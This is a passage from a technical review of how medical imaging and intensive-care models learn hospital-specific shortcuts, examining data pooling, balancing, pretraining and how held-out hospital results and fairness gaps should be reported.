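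A model trained only on MIMIC-CXR gains nothing from recognizing the hospital, because every film comes from the same one. In the pooled data, a MIMIC-CXR film is about five times as likely to show pneumonia as an NIH film, so a model trained on the pool can lower its training loss by predicting a higher risk for films that look like MIMIC-CXR's and a lower risk for films that look like NIH's. It will then miss more of the NIH patients who have pneumonia. Their films make up only 0.4% of the pool, so those mistakes add little to the average loss.

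The changes in accuracy mostly fit this explanation. A rule that predicts disease from the hospital alone is right about sick patients at hospitals where the disease is common and healthy patients at hospitals where it is rare. In 37 of the 47 settings where pooling did harm, accuracy rose among the patients this rule gets right and fell among those it gets wrong. Compton and colleagues also found that a linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the disease models' features, even for hospitals absent from training. The same features predicted the disease with only 70% to 80% accuracy.

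Some of the harm may instead come from the threshold for calling a film positive. Adding a hospital with little disease lowers the share of positive films in training, so a model may give every film a lower risk. At a fixed threshold, it would then miss more sick patients at both hospitals, even if it couldn't tell the hospitals apart. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 0.16, which suggests that the models were already missing most of the sick patients in some groups. For most diseases, pooling did more harm when the added hospital had a lower prevalence than the original, but both explanations predict that. A developer could fix the threshold problem by choosing a new threshold, but that wouldn't stop a model from using the hospital to predict disease.

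The effect also depended on the disease. Adding a hospital nearly always helped with an enlarged heart and rarely helped with pneumonia, although the prevalence of both varies widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the model relies less on other clues. The larger number of films also helped. When the researchers cut the pooled data to the size of the single hospital's, the share of settings where pooling did harm rose from 43% to 51%.

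### When balancing the data repaired it

Compton and colleagues tried to remove the link between hospital and disease by discarding films of healthy patients from the hospital with the lower prevalence. In the example above, this means keeping 20,200 of NIH's 111,500 films without pneumonia. Both datasets then have a prevalence of 6.8%, so the hospital alone no longer predicts pneumonia.

Balancing improved on the unbalanced pool in 45 of the 47 settings where pooling had done harm, but the balanced pool also beat the model trained on one hospital in only 33 of those 45. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 settings where pooling had already helped, probably because it discarded so many films. Across all settings, models trained on a balanced pool did worse than models trained on a single hospital in 27%, or in 16% when the two training sets were the same size. Balancing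 tended to help most when prevalences differed most.

Lost data doesn't explain every failure. Balancing removes the overall link between hospital and disease, but a link can remain among films that look alike. If a faint shadow can come from either disease or one hospital's scanner, a model that recognizes the scanner can predict better by discounting the shadow, even if the disease is equally common everywhere. Compton and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that balancing can fail when a film doesn't fully reveal its hospital. Consistent with this, balancing failed most often for collapsed lung tissue, and the hospital could be identified less accurately from those models' features than from the others' (93% against 99%). Compton and colleagues did not test reweighting, which gives some films more weight in the loss and discards none.

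Tetteh and colleagues used a different remedy, balanced batches, which draw equal numbers of films from each hospital but don't change the prevalences, so the hospital can still predict the disease. Balanced batches still improved on random batches by about as much as training on much more data did. An existing network trained on eight chest datasets, including all four used by Tetteh and colleagues, scored only 0.02 higher on average than balanced batches, and it had probably seen some of the test films. At PadChest, balanced batches scored 0.90 and 0.91 without any local films, and the larger network scored 0.91.

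### Choosing which hospitals to add

If some hospitals help and others do harm, a developer could try to pick the helpful ones. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) tested this on the 12 largest usable hospitals in eICU, predicting death from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. The models were usually trained on 1,500 stays per hospital and tested on 400. The training data included the target hospital's own records, so this isn't a test on a held-out hospital either.

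With logistic regression, adding data from one other hospital changed AUROC at the target hospital by between -0.01 and +0.08 in the reported examples. Some targets did better even when another hospital's data replaced their own. Hospital 73's AUROC rose by 0.06 this way, but only 1.9% of its patients died, or about 28 in a training set of 1,500. A model trained elsewhere may have done better simply because its training data included more deaths.

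Shen and colleagues tried to predict which hospitals' data would help. They trained a simple classifier to tell each candidate's records from the target's, and used its average score to measure how different the two hospitals were. Models trained at one hospital tended to do worse at the other when the two were more different, with a correlation of −0.30. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not correlate significantly with the change in performance. Leaving the outcomes out of the classifier made almost no difference, so a developer would need only unlabelled records from the new hospital.

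A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation, but the measure worked in one of their case studies. A model trained only on hospital 199's data had an AUROC of 0.842 there. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. (The paper's text calls both groups the "worst three", evidently a misprint.) A mixture of records from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. These differences are small, and the effects on subgroups were erratic. At hospital 199, adding the three similar hospitals lowered accuracy in the worst subgroup from 0.750 to 0.500, which Shen and colleagues attribute to small samples.

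### Pretraining on unlabelled scans

A developer can also start from a network, often called a foundation model, that was pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled data, for example by filling in hidden parts of scans. The developer then fine-tunes it on a few labelled cases.

*Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of FOMO25, a challenge that tested such networks at new hospitals in another country. In its main track, ten teams pretrained their networks on the same 60,529 brain scans. They then fine-tuned the networks on 21 cases from India to detect infarcts (tissue killed by a blocked blood supply), 23 cases from India to outline a type of brain tumour, and 200 cases from Boston to estimate a patient's age. All the test scans came from Danish hospitals.

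The organizers trained two baselines without pretraining. One used the same Indian and Boston cases as the teams, and the other used Danish cases: 80 for infarcts, 25 for tumours and 200 for age. A Dice score of 1 means a perfect outline. The baseline scores are calculated from the reported differences:

| Task | No pretraining, Indian or Boston cases | No pretraining, Danish cases | Best pretrained entry for the task | Overall winner |
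|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarcts, AUROC | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Tumour outline, Dice score | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Age, average error in years | 16.79 | 13.05 | 10.96 | 10.96 |

The best pretrained networks beat both baselines on every task. One baseline was a small model trained on Danish cases from the same site, and pretraining more than closed the gap to it.

The fourth column overstates what a developer could expect, because it shows the best of ten entries, chosen after the test. The team that did best on infarcts had a Dice score of 0.003 on tumours. The overall winner did well on infarcts and age but barely beat the weaker baseline on tumours. Teams could also submit unlimited trial versions to a leaderboard that used other Danish scans. This is close to oracle selection, so tuning may account for part of the lead over the baselines.

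Scale alone did not reliably help. Larger networks had at most a slight advantage, and longer pretraining made no meaningful difference. In a second track, teams could pretrain on any data, but no entry did significantly better overall than the baseline trained on Danish cases. One entry, pretrained on an estimated million or more scans, finished sixth of nine. Another network in the second track gave the best age estimates in either track, with an average error of 6.80 years. Munk and colleagues cite this network as evidence that ordinary supervised training remains highly competitive when labelled data is plentiful.

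FOMO25 compared pretraining methods, so it doesn't show whether adding an invariance penalty would help. Galstyan and colleagues tested domain generalization methods on tissue slides and found that they added almost nothing to frozen pretrained features.

The question is still open for chest radiographs. The RAD-DINO study didn't compare algorithms, and Zhang and colleagues started every network from ImageNet weights.

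### How much outside data is enough?

*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2025) describes ICareFM, the largest pretraining effort in intensive care, which used 650,000 patient stays from the United States, Europe and China. The model learns to predict when events will happen and needs no separate diagnostic labels. Burger and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed conventional models and other recent foundation models, including at hospitals outside its training data.

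Londschien and colleagues, who share several authors with that paper, describe its scaling result as a square-root rule. Quadrupling the outside data improves predictions about as much as doubling the local data. If *N* is the amount of outside data and *n* is the number of local patients it is worth, then:

$$n\ \propto\ \sqrt{N}$$

Suppose 650,000 outside stays are worth as much as 2,000 local patients. Making the outside data worth 4,000 would take four times as many stays, or 2.6 million, and making it worth 8,000 would take sixteen times as many, or 10.4 million. A hospital that can collect a few thousand more of its own records may therefore gain more from them than from collecting far more outside data.

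On several databases, anchor regression's penalty roughly doubled the number of local patients that the outside data was worth. By this rule, that is like having four times as much outside data. The comparison is loose because the gains depended on penalty weights picked with hindsight and the rule comes from a different kind of model. But it suggests that a better algorithm could help as much as a lot more data if developers had a reliable way to tune it.

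Smaller studies suggest that pretraining matters most where labels are scarce. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) describes a network pretrained on pooled intensive-care records and fine-tuned to predict death on a dataset outside the pool. It beat models trained without pretraining, particularly when fewer than 5,000 cases were available. The source of the pretraining data also matters. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, a model pretrained on Stanford's health records did significantly better on MIMIC than one pretrained at SickKids, a children's hospital. The Stanford model also did better at SickKids than a model pretrained on MIMIC.

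### A few local patients

Fine-tuning on a few labelled patients from the new hospital can help a great deal, as a single slide did on Camelyon17, though this is adaptation rather than domain generalization.

Londschien and colleagues measured how the best use of outside data changes as a hospital collects data from more of its own patients. They used nine intensive-care databases to compare a model trained elsewhere, the same model refitted to local patients, and a model trained only on local patients.

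| Local patients available | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Very few | Use the outside model as it is |
| An intermediate number | Refit the outside model to local patients |
| Many | Ignore the outside data and train locally |

For linear regression, refitting means fitting the local patients while staying close to the outside model. If *b*<sub>out</sub> contains the outside model's coefficients, the refitted coefficients *b* minimize:

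$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{local}}(y_i-x_i b)^2+\alpha\,\|b-b_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

A large *α* keeps the model close to the outside model, and an *α* of zero removes the outside model's influence. With *α* fixed, each new patient adds to the first term but not to the second, so the local data gradually outweighs the outside model. For decision trees, the researchers kept each tree's splits and updated only the values at the ends of its branches. They chose the strength of the adjustment by cross-validation on the local patients, so this method avoids the tuning problem faced by a hospital without any labelled data.

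For eICU, HiRID, AUMCdb, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, the outside data helped about as much as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and it stopped helping once a hospital had roughly 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. The top of the second range is partly projected from curves that extend beyond the available data, because some of the databases have far fewer than 50,000 patients.

By contrast, the outside data was worth fewer than 100 local patients for predicting creatinine at the children's hospital, and more data from adults would not necessarily have raised that number. Salzburg's database was also unusual, although it was one of the six core databases and comes from a European hospital. A developer would have had trouble guessing this from the type of hospital alone.

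Whether it helps to start from another hospital's model also depends on the task. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* compares starting from a MIMIC model with training a new one on local data. For predicting discharge from intensive care, the new model scored higher on all three datasets (0.823 against 0.815 in Amsterdam, 0.716 against 0.698 on eICU, and 0.759 against 0.734 on HiRID). Discharge depends on free beds and local policy as well as on the patient's condition, so another hospital's records may help little. For predicting mortality, the paper recommends adapting the MIMIC model.

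## What does a held-out hospital result say about whether a shortcut was removed?

A better score at a held-out hospital is weak evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut, because the score can rise for unrelated reasons. A model can also drop the shortcut without scoring any higher. Papers often present a better score together with a claim that a shortcut was removed. For example, *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* combines better predictions on external films with a claim about independence from confounders.

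Separating the two requires a definition of reliance that doesn't involve accuracy. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> be a film with the shortcut present, *x*<sub>0</sub> the same film with the shortcut absent, and *f* the model's predicted probability of disease. One simple definition is the average change in the prediction:

$$\text{reliance}(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x_1)-f(x_0)\big|$$

Reliance is zero if adding or removing the shortcut never changes the prediction. The formula doesn't contain the diagnosis, so a model's overall accuracy doesn't determine its reliance.

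### Four combinations of reliance and performance

| | Held-out performance rose | Held-out performance did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliance fell** | The shortcut was misleading at the new hospital, and the model kept enough real signs of disease | The shortcut also worked at the new hospital, the model lost useful signs along with it, or other differences between hospitals mattered more |
| **Reliance did not fall** | Better tuning, stronger regularization, more data or pretraining improved the model in other ways, or the model used a shortcut that works there | The method changed little, or it changed the model only on films like those in the training data |

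The film marker example shows how much the result depends on which hospital is held out. Suppose a method works perfectly, replacing a model that follows the marker with one that follows the true sign of disease, which is right for 75% of patients at every hospital.

| How often the marker is right at the held-out hospital | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
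| 90% | 90% | 75% | −15 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | +65 |

The method did the same thing in all three rows, but a researcher who tested at only one hospital could conclude that it was harmful, useless or excellent.

A score can also rise while the model relies on the marker as much as before. Suppose a model relies on the marker alone, and the marker is right for 90% of patients at the new hospital, but the model misreads it on a fifth of films because the images are too small. The model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 74%. With larger images, it reads every marker correctly and its accuracy rises to 90%, a 16-point gain that comes entirely from reading the shortcut better.

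Bayes' rule gives a way to judge how much a higher score should count:

$$\frac{P(\text{removed}\mid\text{rise})}{P(\text{not removed}\mid\text{rise})}=\frac{P(\text{removed})}{P(\text{not removed})}\times\frac{P(\text{rise}\mid\text{removed})}{P(\text{rise}\mid\text{not removed})}$$

Suppose a method that leaves the shortcut in place still beats ordinary training half the time by luck, while a method that removes it wins at three out of four hospitals. A win is then 1.5 times as likely if the shortcut was removed. Someone who gave removal a 20% chance before the test should give it about 27% after seeing the method win. A performance gain too large for luck or tuning to explain would be stronger evidence, but only if the researchers had ruled out other improvements as the cause.

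### Higher scores with the shortcut still in use

Chest drains give a real example of performance rising without much change in how a model depends on a shortcut. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained ordinary networks on CheXpert to detect pneumothorax, using between 4,000 and 24,000 films, and tested them on NIH films. Each test set had 300 films with pneumothorax and 300 without. The researchers changed only whether the patients with pneumothorax had drains. These are the AUROCs on NIH films, averaged over three samples of training data:

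| Training films | Half with drains | All with drains | None with drains | Difference between all and none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.677 | 0.753 | 0.582 | 0.171 |
| 8,000 | 0.708 | 0.768 | 0.633 | 0.135 |
| 16,000 | 0.709 | 0.768 | 0.644 | 0.124 |
| 24,000 | 0.744 | 0.811 | 0.655 | 0.156 |

More training data raised the score on the mixed test set by 0.067, more than any domain generalization algorithm did in Zhang and colleagues' chest benchmark. The difference between patients with and without drains fell from 0.171 to 0.156, which is well within the noise. Nothing in the training was meant to stop the model from relying on drains, and there is no sign that the extra data did so. If a new algorithm had produced the same rise in score, its developers might have credited it with removing the shortcut.

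The difference was about twice as large at NIH as on new CheXpert films, where the largest training set gave 0.847 with drains and 0.767 without. The model's use of drains may therefore have transferred to the new hospital better than its use of other evidence for pneumothorax. The difference reflects more than reliance on drains, however, because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax untreated, and a small one is harder to see even for a model that ignores drains. The test sets also contain no patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, so they cannot be used to measure how often a drain causes a false alarm.

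Compton and colleagues warn that better worst-group accuracy after pooling hospitals does not rule out shortcut learning, because the extra data can help more than the shortcut harms. Their counts support this. A rule based on the hospital alone would misclassify two of the four patient groups. One of those two had the lowest accuracy in 92 of the 108 settings with pooled data, including 48 of the 61 where pooling had not lowered worst-group accuracy. If the hospital played no role in the predictions, we might expect this in about half the settings. That is only a rough estimate, because a model with a high threshold will do worst on sick patients even if it ignores the hospital.

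The same caution applies to large pretrained models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examines a chest X-ray model on five public datasets from several countries. It reports that the model's features contain substantial information about patients' race and other characteristics, and that the model misses disease more often in some groups, such as Black women. These gaps between groups were larger than the gaps in board-certified radiologists' readings. A model can do well on average at many hospitals and still have this problem.

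### Lower reliance without higher scores

Removing a shortcut doesn't change the score when the shortcut works about as well as what replaces it, as in the middle row of the marker table. Removing the shortcut lowers the score at hospitals where it works better. A model that stopped using chest drains to detect pneumothorax could easily lose AUROC at a hospital that treats nearly every case with a drain.

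A method can also remove useful signs along with the shortcut. That may be why making the hospital harder to identify from the features did not reduce errors on Camelyon17. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because Galstyan and colleagues measured whether the features identified the hospital, not whether the predictions depended on it. They conclude that domain-invariant features are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new domains.

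Other differences between hospitals, such as labelling habits, can hide a real improvement from removing a shortcut, and so can random variation. With ordinary training, the pneumonia score at PadChest varied so much between repeats that a true gain of 0.02 could easily have gone unnoticed.

The clearest case of lower reliance on a shortcut and higher performance is Zhang and colleagues' gender experiment on intensive-care records, where leaving gender out of the input raised ordinary training's AUROC. They knew the shortcut was gone from the input because they had deleted its column, and that it was misleading in the South because they had designed the experiment that way. A developer with real radiographs usually doesn't know whether a shortcut has been removed or whether it would mislead the model at a new hospital.

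### COVID-19 detectors that failed only partly

DeGrave and colleagues studied COVID-19 models that kept about half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. The remaining performance is harder to interpret than the loss.

They built two datasets. Dataset I combined 408 films from a COVID-19 collection, which its organizers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative films from NIH. Dataset II combined 1,596 positive films from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain with 96,270 negative films from PadChest, which comes from the same region. The researchers expected Dataset II to contain fewer misleading differences. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUROCs:

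| Training data | New films from the same dataset | Films from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The model trained on Dataset I kept 53% of its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5: the advantage fell from 0.492 to 0.26. The model trained on Dataset II kept 40%. Taking both kinds of films from one region did not solve the problem.

Both datasets still took their positive and negative films from separate collections, which DeGrave and colleagues call worst-case confounding. Joseph Janizek, one of the study's lead authors, says in the University of Washington's *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (2021) that this confounding lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets". Adversarial training can't fix the problem, because when the source and the diagnosis always coincide, removing information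 about the source from the features also removes information about the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues make this point about domain adaptation, but it also applies to a hospital adversary in domain generalization. They recommend that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

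The researchers also checked other explanations for the lost performance. Simpler networks did no better at the new hospitals, so network size was probably not the cause. The labels could also have explained the loss, because films published in papers may show clearer signs of COVID-19 than films from patients with a positive laboratory test. But the loss remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

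The researchers then edited films to test directly whether the model relied on shortcuts. They swapped the corner side markers between one positive and one negative film. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative film rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive film, it fell only from above 99.99% to about 98.7%, although the change in log odds was large. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which changed the output much less. In another negative film, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear on positive films, and the estimated probability rose from about 1 in 76,000 to 0.8%.

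The edits show that the model responded to the markers and to the patient's position. They don't measure how much the model relies on these cues on average, because each example concerns only one or two films. The choice of scale also matters, because the shoulder edit multiplied the odds by more than 600 but would not have changed the diagnosis at a threshold of 50%.

To look for shortcuts nobody had thought of, the researchers trained image-generating networks to make negative films look positive and positive films look negative. The networks changed the lungs, as expected if they had learned the disease, but they also changed side markers, annotations and the edges of the films. The COVID-19 models usually gave the altered films the opposite diagnosis. The changes therefore included features the models used, but the result doesn't show how much the lungs contributed compared with the markers.

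### Did the outside films share the shortcuts?

The score of 0.76 is not reassuring by itself, because shortcuts as well as real signs of disease could have produced it. DeGrave and colleagues name three shortcuts that might have carried over to the outside dataset: the patient's sex, the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's position. Networks could still recognize sex and beam direction on the outside X-rays, with AUROCs of at least 0.949. But a shortcut raises a model's score there only if its correlation with COVID-19 has the same sign in both datasets.

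Beam direction does not meet this condition. In Dataset I, the beam entered from the front in 26% of films in the COVID-19 collection and 40% of the NIH films. In Dataset II, it did so in 58% of the positive films and 5% of the negative ones. A model that learned from Dataset I to associate frontal entry with healthy patients would therefore have done worse on Dataset II by relying on that association. The patient's position is more likely to meet the condition, since DeGrave and colleagues found similar differences in position between positive and negative films in both datasets.

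They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they showed only that some shortcuts could have carried over, and didn't measure how much of the remaining 0.26 came from them. Some of the lost performance may also have come from real signs that look different on another scanner. Editing the shoulders on a large sample of the outside films and recalculating the AUROC would give a better estimate. Their more limited conclusion, that external testing alone can miss a model that relies on shortcuts, doesn't depend on the exact share.

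### Demographic shortcuts on six chest datasets

The largest test of whether removing a shortcut at one hospital helps at others concerns patients' age, race and sex. Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied six chest X-ray datasets, along with skin and eye images, in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). Their 2023 preprint describes the methods and results in detail.

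Yang and colleagues trained most of their models on 357,167 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert, NIH, PadChest, SIIM (a pneumothorax dataset) and VinDr (a dataset from Hanoi). The models predicted effusion, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart or "no finding". The researchers compared ordinary training with five correction methods. They used three of these, GroupDRO, DANN and C-DANN, with demographic groups in place of hospitals. The fourth resampled the data so that the groups were the same size, and the fifth averaged the network's weights during training. Most of these methods require each patient's age, race or sex during training.

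The study measured how well a probe could identify a patient's group from the model's frozen features. It also measured the fairness gap, which is the difference in the model's error rate between groups. For the three diseases, the error rate was the share of sick patients the model missed, and for "no finding", it was the share of sick patients the model called healthy.

At the training hospital, ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the gap between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40 was about 20 points. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. Models whose features contained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five reported combinations of task and group.

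The corrections had drawbacks. For "no finding", models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. They also had lower average precision, which measures how well a model ranks true cases above false alarms.

A model that closes the gap in missed cases between age groups may still be using age. It could recognize young patients and lower its threshold for them, which would close the gap by using age more. This is a particular concern with GroupDRO and resampling, because neither penalizes demographic information in the features. DANN does, so a smaller gap with DANN is better evidence that the shortcut was removed, though its adversary may have missed some of the information.

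### Fairness often failed to transfer

Models with a high AUROC at the training hospital also had a high AUROC on the outside films, but fairness was much less predictable. Yang and colleagues correlated the fairness gaps inside and outside the training hospital for 16 combinations of task and group. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three were between 0 and 0.5. So in half of the combinations, a model's fairness at the training hospital was a poor or even misleading guide to its fairness elsewhere.

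One ordinary model, trained to predict "no finding" from CheXpert films, wrongly cleared men and women at almost the same rate on those films. On MIMIC-CXR films, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. A correction based on the gap at the model's own hospital would have had almost nothing to correct.

Yang and colleagues then tested ways to choose a model that would stay fair on outside datasets. They dropped every model whose AUROC at the training hospital was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then compared each way of choosing among the rest with an oracle that used the outside films to pick the fairest model. Over 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and group, choosing the model with the least demographic information in its features gave a fairness gap closer to the oracle's than choosing the model with the smallest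 fairness gap at the training hospital. Among the algorithms, DANN had the smallest average excess gap over the oracle.

This is the best evidence on real hospital data that removing information about a shortcut can help at other hospitals, although it improved fairness, not overall accuracy. A benchmark that reported only AUROC could have missed the benefit. On Camelyon17, by contrast, removing information about the hospital did not help. One possible reason for the difference is that age and sex look much the same on films from any hospital, so adversarial training on films from Boston can also remove that information from films taken in Hanoi. It can't do the same for the appearance of a hospital that is missing from the training data.

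The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10<sup>−117</sup> for DANN's advantage over ordinary training, but the rank-sum test they used cannot give a value below about 10<sup>−24</sup> when comparing 42 results with 42 others. They probably ran it on the 1,000 bootstrap resamples as if those were separate experiments. The 42 combinations also overlap heavily. CheXpert accounts for 16 of them and is the only outside dataset with race labels, so every result about race comes from one new hospital.

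### Does the mechanism matter if the model works?

Patients need correct predictions, and a hospital might reasonably not care how a model makes them. If a model does well on films from Alicante, its users there gain nothing from learning that it ignores side markers. Removing a shortcut that works could even lead the model to misdiagnose some patients it would have diagnosed correctly. Yang and colleagues add that some demographic features, such as sex in breast cancer, are real causes of disease, so a model should not ignore them completely.

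The difficulty is that a good score at one hospital also depends on its mix of patients. In Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' results on NIH films, the model's AUROC was 0.811 when the patients with pneumothorax had drains and 0.655 when they did not. If a share *p* of these patients have drains and nobody else does, the overall score is:

$$\text{AUROC}=0.811\,p+0.655\,(1-p)$$

The model scores 0.780 where 80% of cases have drains and 0.671 in an emergency department where only 10% do, even though its accuracy for each kind of patient is the same in both places. Even where the average looks good, the model does worst on untreated patients, who have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

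A hospital can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing an outside model on its own data. Haoran Zhang, a lead author on the 2024 study, recommends this in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, since a developer's guarantees of fairness may not transfer. Yang and colleagues also recommend continuously monitoring overall and per-group performance, because the results may not last. A new scanner or treatment policy can change how reliable a shortcut is at the same hospital.

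A hospital that runs such local tests, with separate results for patients without the shortcut, largely doesn't need to know how the model makes its predictions. That knowledge matters when a developer uses results from a few hospitals to predict performance at others, because a model that still relies on the shortcut can fail at the next hospital even if its earlier scores showed no sign of a problem.

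### What a removal claim should report

A claim that a method removed a shortcut should name the shortcut and report:

- **Ordinary training with equal tuning.** The baseline also needs the same augmentation. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that image augmentation improves fairness and makes race harder to detect, so a method that adds augmentation should not get credit for its penalty as well.
- **Several untouched hospitals.** The paper should give a separate score for each and show how well the shortcut predicts the label there.
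- **A same-site reference model at each hospital.** This shows whether there was any loss to recover.
- **A direct measure of reliance.** Researchers should apply it to the new method and to ordinary training alike.

Researchers can check beforehand whether a held-out hospital shares a shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut in a COVID-19 dataset. If such a classifier can separate positive films from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. If one of these classifiers succeeds on a held-out hospital's films, a model's good score there can't show that the model ignores the shortcut.

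The simplest direct measure is accuracy on cases where the shortcut and the label disagree. In the film marker example, a model that follows the marker is wrong about all of these patients, while a model that follows the sign is right about 75% of them. At a hospital where the marker is right 90% of the time, about 100 of every 1,000 patients are disagreement cases, which is enough to measure an accuracy of 75% to within roughly 8 points. But these cases may be unusual in other ways, as untreated pneumothorax is, and under worst-case confounding the training sources contain none.

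Editing the shortcut out of the input avoids comparing different patients. This test needs a control, such as DeGrave and colleagues' random patches, because a model may react to any unnatural change. It also needs many films, so that the result is an average rather than one striking example. Neither measure can detect a shortcut that nobody has identified, so a paper can show at most that the model relies less on the named shortcut. A probe can support this conclusion but can't establish it alone, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use.

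Yang and colleagues' claim that removing demographic information with DANN gives fairer models at new hospitals meets part of this standard:

| What to report | What Yang and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training with equal tuning | Random searches of the same size for all six algorithms, with three seeds for each setting |
| Several untouched hospitals | Five outside datasets, two of them from Bethesda, with models chosen on the training hospital |
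| Same-site reference model | None; the oracle chose the fairest of the models trained elsewhere |
| Direct measure of reliance | A probe and fairness gaps between groups, but no edited films |

The tuning seems fair as described, although the preprint lists 12 settings in one place and 15 in another. Yang and colleagues set the threshold for a positive result separately for each dataset. If they did this for the outside datasets too, those datasets were not fully held out, and the fairness results depend on labelled local films that a new hospital may not have.

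Without a model trained at the test site, we can't tell how small the gaps could have been. If disease is harder to see in very old patients everywhere, even a model trained in Alicante would have a gap for those patients, and we couldn't expect DANN to close it. The oracle shows only which of the available models was fairest.

The fairness gap can partly measure a model's use of age as a shortcut. If an enlarged heart is more common in old patients, then young patients with one are disagreement cases, where age suggests the wrong diagnosis, and the gap includes the share of them that the model misses. But the model may also miss them because their disease is milder. Comparing old and young patients whose hearts are equally enlarged would separate the two explanations, and would require only measuring heart size on each film, without editing images.
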